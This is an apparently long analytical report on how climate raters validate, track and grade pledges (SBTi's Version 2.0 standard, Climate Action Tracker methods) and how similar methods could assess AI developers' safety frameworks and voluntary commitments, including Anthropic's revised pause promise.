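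But the carbon budget stays the same even if a company starts late. A company with 100,000 tonnes of scope 1 emissions in 2025 could emit 437,000 tonnes over the next five years under the new rule, compared with 374,000 under the old one. Targets validated before the change remain valid, so two companies with the same approval may have made different promises, and a reader needs to know when each target was validated.

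### What Version 2.0 changes

On 11 June 2026 the SBTi published Version 2.0 of its Corporate Net-Zero Standard, after two years of revision. The new version sets different duties for two categories of company. Any company with at least €450 million in turnover or 1,000 employees is in Category A. So is any company in a high-income country that has scope 1 and 2 emissions of at least 10,000 tonnes or meets two of three lower thresholds for turnover, employees and balance sheet. All other companies are in Category B. A German company with 300 employees and €60 million in turnover is therefore in Category A, while a Kenyan company of the same size is in Category B.

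| Duty | Category A | Category B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five-year targets for scopes 1 and 2 | Required | Required |
| Five-year target for scope 3 | Required | Optional |
| Plan for meeting the targets | Required, and public within 15 months | Required, but publication is optional |
| Outside assurance of emissions data | Required | Recommended |

A longer-term net zero target is now optional for everyone. The law firm Slaughter and May also points out in *SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0 published* that the SBTi has dropped the wording about limiting warming to 1.5°C.

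Companies can choose among several routes to a target. For scope 1, a company can cut total emissions by the same amount each year, cut emissions per unit of output, or follow a schedule for replacing its plants and machinery. The schedule suits a steelmaker, whose emissions fall mostly when it replaces a furnace. For scope 2, a company can cut emissions or raise its share of low-carbon electricity. For scope 3, it can cut total emissions, increase the share of its suppliers or customers that are moving towards net zero, or set targets for particular activities, such as buying steel.

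In a draft for public comment, SBTi (2026) no longer starts the straight-line method from a fixed percentage. It divides the gap between a company's current emissions and their level at net zero by the number of years remaining. In the worked example, a company's cement production emits 80 tonnes and must fall to 5 tonnes by 2050, a cut of 3 tonnes a year. Its machinery manufacturing emits 20 tonnes and must reach zero by 2040, a cut of about 1.3 tonnes a year. Over five years the company's total emissions fall from 100 to 78.3 tonnes, or by 21.7%. The draft gives 26.6% because a subtraction error puts cement at 60 tonnes in 2030 instead of 65. The values are only illustrative, but the cement cut is 3.75% a year, and the draft method has no 4.2% minimum that would raise it.

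Companies now pursue their targets on a "best-efforts basis". They must use every means within their control and explain any obstacles, but they may miss a target and stay in the scheme. *Introducing the SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0* (Watson, 2026) presents this as part of a move from ambition to implementation. In return, the SBTi gives progress more weight, and a validator assesses each company's results at the end of every five-year cycle. A Category A company must first have an independent party check its figures. The company then sets a new target from its latest emissions. The SBTi intends to require some minimum progress before a company can renew, but has left the details to a manual it has not yet published.

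The assessment is weaker than it sounds, because the straight-line method counts only emissions in the final year. If a company emits 100 tonnes a year and has 25 years to reach zero, it should cut its emissions by 4 tonnes each year. If it cuts nothing for five years, its next target requires cuts of 5 tonnes each year. By then it has emitted 60 tonnes more than planned, and the steeper target does not require it to make up for them.

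The standard takes effect on 1 February 2027, though SBTi's *Main Changes Document* (2026) gives the date as 31 January 2027. Companies can submit targets under the old criteria until 31 January 2028.

### When ambitious and minimal targets get the same approval

NewClimate Institute welcomed the new requirements for plans and progress reports, but its analysis of the new version, *The SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard v2.0* (Hans and Mooldijk, 2026), warned that validation may not distinguish ambitious targets from those that meet only the most basic requirements. Because so many routes are available, similar companies can make promises that are hard to compare. Hans and Mooldijk singled out targets based on the share of suppliers moving towards net zero, because they knew of little evidence that such targets work.

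The SBTi validated the climate targets of two fashion companies, H&M Group and Shein, whose pledges differ widely. H&M Group promised to cut its emissions by 56% by 2030 and to use only renewable electricity across its supply chain. Shein's renewable electricity promise leaves out its value chain, the source of 95% of its emissions, and its 2030 target would allow its emissions to more than double from their 2021 level.

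The problem is older than Version 2.0, since the SBTi approved Shein under the previous version. Any pass mark treats a company that barely meets it like one that far exceeds it, and the new version makes this worse by allowing more kinds of promise to pass. Net Zero Tracker's *Intent to integrity* makes the same criticism, though the two sources are not fully independent because NewClimate has a role in the tracker. The SBTi could reply that its validators must still approve the most lenient exceptions, such as the one for companies that can't reasonably set a target for emissions from the use of their products.

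Hans and Mooldijk suggest adding a "Gold" validation for the best companies. A simpler remedy would be to publish, next to the word "validated", the route each company took and how far its target exceeds the minimum.

### Who pays the validator

The SBTi earns money from the companies whose pledges it validates. It has tried to limit this conflict of interest by having SBTi Services do the checking while the parent charity writes the standards, which stops a single team from relaxing a rule to suit a customer. However, according to SBTi Services' *Criteria Assessment Indicators* (2024), any profits go to the parent. The charity therefore has a financial interest in criteria that many companies can meet, even if every check is scrupulous. The conflict is milder than in a firm with shareholders, and a validator that approved everyone would eventually lose its customers because its approval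 would be worthless.

The SBTi may soon make the separation harder to maintain. Its strategy for 2026 to 2030 includes advisory services, according to Trellis' *6 things to know about SBTi’s new strategic plan*, and it is exploring income from subscriptions. An organisation that advises a company on its target and then approves that target is partly assessing its own advice.

Money was also an issue in the dispute over carbon credits. Companies with large scope 3 emissions could meet their targets much more cheaply if they were allowed to pay for cuts elsewhere. In April 2024 the SBTi's board announced that it planned to let companies use certificates, including carbon credits, toward their scope 3 targets. Staff protested and called for the chief executive to resign. He announced his departure that July, citing personal reasons. *What the SBTi Battle Portends*, from the sustainability consultancy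 BSR, called the dispute a proxy war between steady business progress and the deeper change that climate science demands.

Under Version 2.0, credits still do not count towards targets. Companies can earn separate recognition for funding climate projects, and the top level costs a large company at least $80 for every tonne it still emits. Where a company can't cut emissions directly, the SBTi accepted certificates for goods such as low-carbon steel, as long as the company reports them separately. According to Trellis' *What sustainability leaders are saying about SBTI’s new net-zero standard*, the lack of progress on credits was one of the more common complaints, so the SBTi has at least resisted part of its market.

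Some companies commit and then never submit a target. The SBTi removed the net zero commitments of 239 companies in 2024. A year later only 17, or 7%, had validated targets, according to Reccessary's *Investigation finds SBTi no longer leading choice*, which relays an investigation by the trade publication Trellis. Some had moved to other standards, and others were waiting for the new version. Trellis' *After their net-zero pledges expired, most companies set a course without SBTi* (2025) includes the SBTi's response that net zero submissions more than doubled in 2024, which doesn't contradict the finding. A list of approved companies leaves out those that gave up, so the SBTi's practice of marking them "Commitment Removed" is one of its most useful features.

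### Do validated companies cut their emissions?

The evidence is mixed, and most of it predates Version 2.0. Giesekam, Norman and colleagues (2021), in *Science-Based Targets*, compared the targets of 81 early adopters with their reported progress. Most targets were on track or already met, but just under half of the companies were behind on at least one.

Reported progress can also overstate real progress. Bjørn, Lloyd and colleagues (2022), in *Renewable energy certificates threaten the integrity of corporate science-based targets*, studied 115 companies with such targets. Together the companies reported cutting scope 2 emissions by about 31% between 2015 and 2019, but without renewable energy certificates the cut was about 10%. These certificates let a company count its electricity as renewable because a wind or solar farm elsewhere generated the same amount. Earlier research suggested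 that buying them rarely leads to new wind or solar farms. Version 2.0 partly fixes this by measuring scope 2 emissions targets against the actual power grid, but companies can still choose a target for low-carbon electricity and meet it partly with certificates.

Neither study compared these companies with similar ones that had no validated target, so neither shows that validation caused the cuts. *Science-Based Carbon Emissions Targets* (Freiberg, Grewal and Serafeim, 2021) found that companies with a record of setting and meeting ambitious targets were more likely to join, so good results may partly reflect who signs up. More recent data from the accounting firm PwC, reported by Trellis, show technology companies ahead of schedule on average. But only about a third of the roughly 500 North American companies in the sample had validated targets, so these data don't show whether validation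 causes cuts either.

The strongest case for validation is therefore the modest one that it gives thousands of companies a common way to state their targets and lets outsiders see which companies are falling behind.

### Validating a frontier safety framework

No organisation seems to validate AI developers' safety frameworks in this way, so the following is a proposal modelled on the SBTi's process. A developer would submit its framework before publishing it, and a validator would check it against published criteria:

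| Criterion | Pass or fail today? |
| --- | --- |
| The board has approved the framework | Yes |
| It covers internal use as well as release | Yes |
| Each threshold names a test and the result that counts | Yes |
| Each threshold has a required action and a deadline, such as "before release" | Yes |
| The developer promises a public report for each major model | Yes |
| An outsider could check whether each exception applies | Mostly |
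| The tests would reveal everything a model can do | No |
| The safeguards would stop a determined attacker | No |
| The thresholds are low enough | No |

The last criterion corresponds to the SBTi's minimum emissions cut. A validator can't calculate an equivalent minimum for AI without an agreed limit on risk, so it could approve how a promise is written but not how much it demands. Adding the last three criteria anyway would mean passing or failing promises on expert opinion.

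Google DeepMind's current framework would fail at least three of the other criteria, those on tests, public reports and exceptions. A strict validator might approve none of the leading developers, leaving them little reason to submit, while a lenient one would approve them all and repeat the Shein problem. A validator could avoid this choice by publishing the result for each criterion, because a developer that passed five out of six would get credit for those five and have a clear reason to fix the sixth.

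Developers may also have a legal reason to avoid validation. California can fine a large developer for violating its own framework. A framework precise enough to pass validation would also make violations easier to prove, so a company's lawyers might prefer vaguer wording. Validation would work better if lawmakers or large customers required it.

Some of the SBTi's rules would need to change for AI. Its targets last five years, but Google DeepMind published four versions of its framework in about two years. Each approval should therefore cover one version and lapse when the text changes, which would also expose any weakening. The SBTi gives large companies 15 months after validation to publish their plans. AI developers could release several models in that time, so the validator should require them to publish their whole framework before their next release.

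The expiry rule for commitments would work for AI almost unchanged. A public list could have marked each Seoul signatory without a framework as overdue once its deadline passed.

A validator paid by the companies it assesses would have a much worse conflict of interest in AI, because there are so few developers. If all its clients pay equally, a validator with 11,000 of them loses less than 0.01% of its income when one leaves, while a validator with twelve loses more than 8%, and the company that leaves may be the most famous. Developers could instead pay into a common fund whether or not they pass, and someone else could assign their validators. The validator should also not help developers write their frameworks, which SaferAI did for G42.

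### What an approved developer could say

The SBTi's rules on claims are worth copying. A company that cuts its own measured emissions can claim a reduction. If it buys low-carbon steel certificates that do not change those emissions, it can claim only to have contributed to cleaner steelmaking. The SBTi also says that approving a company's plan does not mean endorsing the plan's quality or feasibility.

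An approved AI developer could say, for example, that "version 4 of our framework met the validator's published criteria for clarity and coverage in March 2027". It should not say that its models are safe, that its thresholds are strict enough, or that it has followed the framework, because the validator would not have checked these claims. The scheme's name can also mislead people. "Science-based" suggests that a target is strong enough, and a label such as "safety-validated" would be misleading in the same way, whatever the small print said.

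### Possible validators

Several arrangements could provide some of what a validator needs. California and Illinois have both looked to outside auditors, California through a registry and Illinois through audits from 2028. A registry can settle who is qualified to audit, and a legal duty prevents developers from opting out. But an auditor also needs criteria. If the only standard is the developer's own framework, the audit checks only whether the developer followed it, and a vague framework makes the audit easy to pass.

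In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord. The Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The auditors would be more independent if the companies did not choose and pay them directly. They could act as validators if someone published a common set of criteria and each company's result.

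Anthropic has also committed to having third-party evaluators work inside the company, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). OpenAI has pledged to do the same. Embedded evaluators could see test results and security practices that no framework reveals, so they could begin to answer the questions marked "No" in the table. But they would rely on the company for access and might come to see its problems as it does. They would be more useful if they could publish their findings without the company's approval.

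## Checking whether pledges are kept and re-rating them when they change

Validators check what a pledge contains when a company submits it. They can't tell whether the company will keep it, and by the deadline it is too late to change course. Climate raters therefore estimate, years before the deadline, whether a government is on track to meet its target. They also need rules for what happens to a rating when the government changes or drops the target.

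### Seeing a miss years ahead

The Climate Action Tracker rates a government's policies separately from its targets. To rate the policies, it estimates how much the country will emit if it fully implements those it already has. Comparing this estimate with the target shows whether the government is doing enough to meet it. The comparison can also show that the government is far enough ahead to promise more.

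According to Climate Action Tracker's *Estimating national emissions*, the team goes through roughly these steps:

1. Convert the target into tonnes of emissions in the target year, leaving out forests and other land use.
2. Find an existing projection of the country's emissions, from its government, independent researchers or an international body such as the International Energy Agency.
3. Check which sectors, gases and policies the projection covers, and whether its assumptions about economic growth are sound.
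4. Estimate the effect of important policies that the projection leaves out, for example because the government adopted them later.
5. Count only part of a policy's effect if political resistance or technical problems are likely to hold it back.
6. Adjust the result to fit the country's recorded emissions.

Some governments promise to cut emissions per unit of GDP, which makes their targets harder to convert into emissions limits. Suppose a country emits 500 million tonnes (Mt), has a GDP of $1 trillion, and promises to cut emissions per dollar by 40%. If its GDP doubles by the target year, it can emit 600 Mt and keep its promise. If GDP grows by only 80%, the limit is 540 Mt. A new growth forecast can therefore change the estimated limit even if policy stays the same.

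The method for estimating a policy's effect depends on the policy. *Tracking climate mitigation efforts in 30 major emitters* (Nascimento, Kuramochi and colleagues, 2021) explains the calculations behind a set of projections based largely on the tracker's. For fuel efficiency standards, the projections often use a stock turnover model, which follows how quickly new vehicles replace old ones. In a country with 10 million cars that each emit 2 tonnes a year, a rule that halves the emissions of new cars has no effect until people buy them. If drivers replace a fifteenth of the fleet each year, 40% of the cars will meet the standard after six years, and the fleet will emit 16 Mt a year instead of 20 Mt. The projections include carbon taxes and subsidies only if another institution has already estimated their effect, so they can leave out an important policy.

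The final step, adjusting a projection to match a country's recorded emissions, can decide whether the country seems to be on course. Suppose an outside projection has emissions falling from 110 Mt to 55 Mt, but the country's own records put the starting level at 100 Mt. The Climate Action Tracker often applies the projected rate of change to the recorded figure, which gives 50 Mt. Nascimento and colleagues subtract the initial 10 Mt difference throughout, which gives 45 Mt. If the target is 48 Mt, the country is projected to miss it under the first method but meet it under the second.

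Such differences matter less when the gap is large. In late 2024 the Biden administration promised to cut US net emissions to 61–66% below their 2005 level by 2035. Climate Action Tracker's *2035 NDC Target Overview* (2025) converts this into 2,858–3,434 Mt, excluding land use, and projects emissions of 3,780–5,071 Mt under the policies of the time. Even the lowest projection is about 10% above the weaker end of the target, so the shortfall was visible ten years before the deadline.

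The method exposes weak targets too. India has promised to raise the share of its power capacity that does not use fossil fuels to 60% by 2035. Existing policies will probably get it there by 2030 or earlier, while its emissions continue to rise, according to an item in Climate Action Tracker's *Without rapid climate action, the world is heading to "irrecoverable overshoot"*. The United Arab Emirates has the opposite problem. Climate Action Tracker's *UAE's new 2035 target lacks credible plan to get there* puts its projected 2030 emissions at 22% above its 2030 target and 53% above its 2035 target. It would have to cut emissions by about 35% in five years to recover. (The press release gives more than 50%, apparently because it measured the gap against the target instead of against the 2030 level.)

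A projection of this kind assumes that current policies stay in force. It is not a forecast of what a government will do, and the next government may repeal those policies. Climate Action Tracker's *USA* projects that US emissions in 2030 will be 20–25% below their 2005 level under the Trump administration's policies. The projection for the Biden administration's policies was 30–40%. Both figures could be right, since they assume different laws.

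### What AI has in place of emissions

The tracker's team can do all this because governments keep records of emissions and because policies act on things that change slowly. The team still usually has to estimate the last two or three years of emissions itself, and the corrections for old data can be large. But a coal plant or a car will still be there in five years, and engineers know how much carbon dioxide it emits for each tonne of fuel.

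AI has no counterpart to the emissions record or the models of policy effects. Test scores measure what a model can do, which indicates the danger more than the company's efforts to control it. Developers can also strengthen or weaken their safeguards very quickly. The main attempts to check whether companies keep their commitments have therefore looked at what companies have already done, or at least at what they have published about it.

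### Sixteen companies and eight commitments

The most systematic check so far is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It scored all 16 companies that had signed the White House commitments. Seven signed in July 2023, eight that September, and Apple in July 2024.

The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. A company got a point for each indicator that its own publications showed it had met. The researchers accepted evidence published up to 31 December 2024 and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Where an indicator concerned a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship.

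The researchers searched company documents by hand and used an AI search tool to find more. Two of them then independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, giving a source and a quotation for each, and the whole team discussed the disagreements. The two scorers agreed on 363 combinations, or 75.6%. The paper calls this substantial, but chance alone would produce about 50% agreement if both scorers awarded points at the final rate. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, would then be only about 0.5. Much of the disagreement arose because the commitments were vague.

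OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%. The average was 53%, the figure in the abstract of the paper's full version; other versions of the abstract give 52% or 54%. The companies did very differently on different commitments:

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
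| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Sharing information | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 17% |

Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. The abstract gives the average score as 17%, but the body of the paper gives 22.9%. The difference is due to Palantir, which the text counts among the eleven but the tables credit with all three points. The text is probably right, since it also names Anthropic as the only company to disclose a programme against insider threats. Readers can find this inconsistency only because the paper includes every score.

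The high score for marking AI-generated content also needs correcting, because half the companies made no audio or image models and got the points because they had nothing to mark. It would have been better to record "not applicable" and leave the indicator out of those companies' totals. A company that scored 13 out of 30 (43%) with those four points would then score 9 out of 26 (35%). The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84%, so the high score is mostly real.

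The scores for sharing information support the earlier suspicion that this promise was undemanding. All 16 companies got the point for joining a forum, because they all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Only seven got the point for a forum that shares information on risks, and only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, through agreements that let the institute test their models.

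Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for everyone else. This doesn't show that membership makes companies keep their promises, because the members include the largest developers, which have more staff to write reports and more to report. Wang and colleagues also point out that the study can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did.

A low score also doesn't always mean a broken promise. The commitments about particular models apply only to models above a certain level, which the September 2023 version set at the company's own best model. They required little of a company that had released nothing stronger by the end of 2024, but the researchers scored its flagship model anyway.

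### When undisclosed action earns nothing

The study's most important rule is that a company gets no credit for anything it has not published. The researchers acknowledge that a company may be keeping a promise without telling anyone, and that only the commitment on public reporting requires companies to publish. They defend the rule by arguing that the pledges were public, that the companies say they support transparency, and that each company can raise its score by disclosing more.

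This rule is sensible for scoring accountability, but it measures delivery poorly. On weight security, 16 companies scored on three indicators earned eight of 48 available points. If the companies' publications are accurate, they could have kept anywhere from eight to 48 promises. A climate rater could not grade a country whose estimated emissions had a range that wide.

Security justifies withholding some information. But for each of the three indicators, at least one company's public documents were enough to satisfy it, so some disclosure can be safe. For example, a company can disclose that it has a programme against insider threats without describing how the programme works.

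The rule also ignores evidence that a company has done badly. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first companies signed, relays a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o into one week. A whistleblower told the Post that staff planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI still scored 100% on red-teaming in the study, because its own documents described tests covering every required risk. Readers need to see both the score and the report of rushed testing, since both accounts may be true.

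Asking companies directly doesn't solve the problem. In December 2024 the Brennan Center for Justice, a US law and policy institute, asked signatories for details of what they had done. Amazon (2025) replied that security was a priority across the company but named no measure specific to model weights. Google addressed the commitments one by one, and on weight security it cited its general security framework, its central security teams and an industry coalition. Neither company's answer on weight security mentioned insider threats or how many people could access the weights.

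A better scoring rule would replace the zero with three entries: "evidence found", "contradicted by evidence" and "no evidence either way". A fourth, "confirmed by an outside auditor", would let a company earn credit for security measures it can't publish. The rater could still report a percentage, but should call it the share of promises with public evidence.

### Early signs of delivery

Reviewing company documents once a year is also slow. Wang and colleagues published scores in 2025 that used evidence from 2024 to assess promises made in 2023. Climate raters have had a similar problem with new targets, since policies take years to show up in emissions. Climate Transparency's *Climate Policy Implementation Check* (2023) tries to solve it by checking early on whether governments are putting in place the policies their NDCs need, and combining the results into ratings.

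AI raters could do the same by looking for the things a company would have to do now in order to keep its promise later. The following list is a proposal, and outsiders could see some of the signs much more easily than others:

| Sign | What it would show | What outsiders can see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Money and computing power for safety work | Whether the company is paying for what it promised | Almost nothing, unless the company or its staff disclose it |
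| Safety staff | Whether enough people are there to do the work | Some: job adverts, professional profiles, resignations |
| Evaluations finished before release | Whether the results could have changed the decision | The release date, but often not the test dates |
| Access for outside testers | Whether anyone independent has checked | Some, if the testers may publish |
| Safeguards for the next threshold | Whether protection will be ready in time | Very little |
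| Promised reports | Whether the company meets its own deadlines | Everything |

Budgets are the closest match to climate policy, because a safety team can't run large experiments without computing power. They are also easy to promise and hard to check. In July 2023 OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured to controlling future AI systems much smarter than people. The company dissolved the team doing this work in May 2024, and Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything close to that share. Outsiders learned of the shortfall only after the team was gone. If OpenAI had published the team's share every quarter, a rater could have seen within months that the company was likely to miss its pledge.

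The easiest improvement would be for companies to state in each safety report when they finished training the model, finished testing it for dangerous capabilities, and released it. If the tests ended after the release, the company broke any promise to test first. If they ended the day before, the company may have kept its promise, but nobody had much time to act on the results. Publishing these dates would not give attackers any useful information.

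Projecting whether safeguards will be ready in time would come closest to what the Climate Action Tracker does. Suppose a developer promises stronger security before any model reaches 80% on a test of cyberattack skills. Its last three models, released six months apart, scored 35%, 50% and 65%. On that trend, the next model will reach the threshold in six months. If the security upgrade takes eighteen months, the developer is on course to either delay the model or break its promise, and a rater could warn of this now.

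The calculation is crude, because test scores don't rise in straight lines and one new training method can make three data points useless as a guide. It also needs a numerical threshold, which many frameworks lack, and an honest date for the upgrade. But raters would only have to estimate whether the upgrade will arrive before the model does, not how much it reduces the risk of catastrophe. The timing is the most useful thing to know about a conditional pledge.

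### Each pledge must go further than the last

Raters also have to deal with pledges that change before they come due. Under Article 4 of the Paris Agreement, each new NDC "will represent a progression" beyond the country's current one, and a country may adjust its NDC at any time to make it more ambitious. No body can reject an NDC that falls short, so in practice independent raters check whether countries follow the rule.

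The rule is weaker than it looks, because the new pledge usually has a later date. Suppose a country promised to cut emissions by 40% between 2010 and 2030, or 2 percentage points a year. It then promises 44% by 2035. The new cut is larger, so the government can claim progress, but the new pledge lets its cuts slow to less than 1 point a year after 2030.

The Climate Action Tracker looks at the 2030 and 2035 targets together, which stops a government from offsetting a weak 2030 target with an implausible drop afterwards. According to its *CAT 2035 Climate Target Update Tracker*, a 2035 target counts as compatible with 1.5°C if both targets are below the country's modelled domestic pathway. If the 2030 target is only close to the pathway, the 2035 target can still qualify as long as the country could reasonably get from one to the other.

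The team also labels whether a new submission is stronger than the old one. Before the UN climate conference of November 2024, it counted 69 updates since 2022. It did not analyse 27 of them, and only five of the other 42 were stronger. By June 2025, 11 of the roughly 40 governments it follows had submitted 2035 targets, according to Climate Action Tracker's *Mid-year check on climate plans*, and none had strengthened its 2030 target. The US submission included a much larger cut for 2035 but left the 2030 target unchanged.

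The Seoul commitments contain no progression rule, but a rater could still apply one to each clause. Google DeepMind's higher security standard for misuse risks would count as progress, and its vaguer threshold for automated AI research as a retreat. These changes can't be offset against each other, so a single label for the whole document would mostly hide what changed.

When a rating changes, raters should also check whether the pledge changed or only their own method. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2025) lowered its estimate of warming under current policies from 2.7°C to 2.6°C, and attributed the change largely to improved treatment of China's emissions. A rater of AI commitments that revises its criteria should rescore a company's old framework under the new criteria before announcing that the company has improved.

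### When a government drops its target

The United States has now left the Paris Agreement twice, so there is some precedent for rating an abandoned pledge. During the first withdrawal, the Climate Action Tracker (2020) rated the country "Critically insufficient" because leaving the agreement annulled its NDC. The Climate Action Tracker (2018) also rated the old target, a 26–28% cut by 2025, as if it were still in force. That rating was "Insufficient", so readers could see how much the country had given up by withdrawing.

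The second US withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026, according to ECIU's *US formally withdraws from Paris Agreement* (2026). The team now rates having no target the same as having a very weak one, so the US gets "Critically insufficient" for its NDC against both benchmarks. Its policies get "Highly insufficient", one grade better, because emissions are still falling. The February 2025 analysis of the Biden administration's 2035 target remains on the website, with a note on when the team wrote it. The page also presents the target as a possible guide for states and cities that still want to cut emissions.

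### Re-rating Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's change to its Responsible Scaling Policy is harder to rate because the company replaced a strong promise with a weaker one instead of dropping it. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to pause training or hold back a model if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

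Anthropic mainly argued that a pause by one company could leave the world less safe. If careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do research on the most capable models. Anthropic also argued that one company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone. RAND's security researchers likewise doubted that any company could reach SL5 without government help. In place of the old commitment, Anthropic promised safety roadmaps and regular reports on the risks of its models.

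Critics reply that competition was the reason for making the promise. A company with a comfortable lead can pause without losing it, so a promise that applies only then will seldom require the company to give anything up. The promise does not apply in a close race, when developers are most tempted to cut corners. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index accused Anthropic and three other companies of "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

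Anthropic may well be right that pausing alone would achieve little, but this was as foreseeable in 2023, when it made the promise, as in 2026. The old promise was less absolute than it sounded, because version 2.2 already had an exception for rivals with weaker safeguards.

A rater doesn't have to settle the argument to record what happened. In the study of twelve frameworks by Stelling and colleagues, Anthropic's earlier policy scored 50% for its commitment to halt development. Suppose the new clause deserves 25%, since it keeps a promise to pause but only in narrower circumstances. (That mark is an assumption for the sake of the example.) The result then depends on the rule for changed pledges:

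| Rule | What the reader sees |
| --- | --- |
| Grade only the current text | 25% |
| Also record the direction of change | 25%, weakened in February 2026 |
| Keep the abandoned pledge on the record | 25% now; 50% for the earlier pledge, withdrawn in February 2026, with the old wording and Anthropic's reasons |

Grading only the current text is simple and treats every company alike. A company that had always promised what Anthropic promises now would also get 25%, which is fair as a judgment of the promise. But a reader in 2027 will not know from the grade that Anthropic's promise was weakened. If companies know that raters ignore earlier promises, they can make a bold promise for publicity and withdraw it when it becomes expensive.

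Recording the direction of a change fixes this only temporarily. If the pause clause is the same in version 3.1, the next rating will read "25%, unchanged". A rater could avoid this by comparing each text with the strongest earlier version instead of the most recent one. Raters also need to label each clause separately, because the same revision strengthened Anthropic's promises on reporting and weakened its promise to pause.

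Both of these rules lose the content of the old promise, which a rater needs to test it. With the abandoned pledge on the record, a rater can check whether the old policy would have required a pause for each new model. If it would not have required one for three years, the change made little practical difference, and Anthropic's critics were too harsh. If it would have required one for the next model, the company withdrew its promise shortly before it would have had to keep it. The test must include the old exception for rivals, and it needs evidence about safeguards that the company might not publish, so the answer will sometimes be "unknown".

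A permanent record can make companies that made promises look worse than companies that made none. A developer that never offered to pause has nothing to withdraw, so its page will look cleaner than Anthropic's. This would be a serious flaw if the record lowered the grade. For the same reason, a rater should not copy the Climate Action Tracker's treatment of the United States and give a weakened promise the lowest mark. That would rate Anthropic the same as companies that promised nothing, and would have given it no reason to keep even the weaker clause.

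If the grade depends only on the current text, Anthropic still scores 25% and the silent company scores zero, with the history shown beside the grade. A company that had a good reason for the change can state it there. Some changes will be corrections, such as replacing a test that no longer measures anything. A rater can label them as corrections if the company shows that the new threshold would be triggered at least as early as the old one.

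Keeping the abandoned pledge is therefore the best of the three rules, provided that the rater grades the text now in force. This takes very little work, since someone only has to save each version of a framework on the day it appears. The old entry could leave the summary page once the company's current promise is at least as strong as the abandoned one, but it should stay in the archive. Outsiders will need the full history to judge how reliable the company's later promises are.

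## Combining separate marks into one grade

Raters give each country or company several marks, covering its target, its policies and any promises it has weakened. Most raters combine these marks into a single grade because readers usually want one answer. The rule they use to combine them can change the ranking.

### Averaging, then rounding down

The Climate Action Tracker grades a government's target against both of its benchmarks, the modelled domestic pathway and the fair share range. It also grades the government's policies and, for some rich countries, the money they provide for cutting emissions abroad. With the grades numbered from 1 ("1.5°C Paris Agreement compatible") to 5 ("Critically insufficient"), the rule works like this:

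1. Grade the policies against whichever benchmark is more favourable to the country.
2. If the country has a climate finance mark, compare it with the mark for its target against the fair share range, and keep the better one.
3. Average the result with the mark for its target against the domestic pathway.
4. Average that figure with the mark for policies.
5. If the answer falls between two grades, give the poorer one.

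Targets and policies each count for half. Net zero targets don't count at all, because the team thinks that near-term cuts will decide whether countries ever reach them. The 2021 method document works through two examples, Japan and Ethiopia:

| | Japan | Ethiopia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target against domestic pathway | 2 | 4 |
| Target against fair share range | 3 | 1 |
| Climate finance | 5 | No mark |
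| Better of fair share and finance | 3 | 1 |
| Average for targets | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Policies | 3 | 1 |
| Average of targets and policies | 2.75 | 1.75 |
| Overall grade | 3, "Insufficient" | 2, "Almost sufficient" |

Japan has the worst possible mark for climate finance, but this does not affect its grade. According to the method's diagram, the team takes "the better of the two" marks for finance and fair share. The text says only that the team combines them and that good finance can help. Taking the better mark makes sense if setting a stronger target and paying for cuts abroad are two ways of meeting the same duty. But a government with a poor target can then neglect climate finance without lowering its grade. Averaging the two marks would not have changed Japan's grade, since its targets would have averaged 3 and its overall grade would still have been 3.

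Rounding to the poorer grade has a larger effect. If Japan had the best possible mark for climate finance, its targets would average 1.5 and its overall figure would be 2.25, which is still "Insufficient". Improving only its policies, by one grade, would also give 2.25. Japan would have to do both to get a better overall grade. The team wants governments to act in every area, and this rule encourages that, but a government that makes one real improvement may not get a better grade for it.

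A country gets the best overall grade only if every mark that counts is a 1, because a single 2 raises the average above 1 and the rounding then gives a worse grade.

Ethiopia shows how much the choice of benchmark for policies matters. Its emissions would keep rising under the policies it had in 2021, but it is poor and has emitted little, so those policies got the best mark against the fair share range. If the team had used the domestic pathway instead and given the policies a 4, the mark Ethiopia's target got on that benchmark, the overall figure would have been 3.25 and the grade "Highly insufficient". The actual grade, "Almost sufficient", is a reasonable judgment against Ethiopia's fair share, but it would mislead a reader who took it to describe where the country's emissions are heading.

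### Fixed weights and three empty places

The Climate Change Performance Index (CCPI) ranks countries by a points score. Germanwatch, a German environmental group, publishes it every year with NewClimate Institute. Greenhouse gas emissions count for 40% of a country's score, and renewable energy, energy use and climate policy for 20% each. The first three categories have four indicators each: the current level, the past trend, whether the current level is compatible with keeping warming well below 2°C, and whether the country's target is. Climate policy has two indicators, which rely on a questionnaire that about 450 national experts complete. Policies therefore count for much less than they do in the Climate Action Tracker's grade, though good policies should improve the other scores after a few years.

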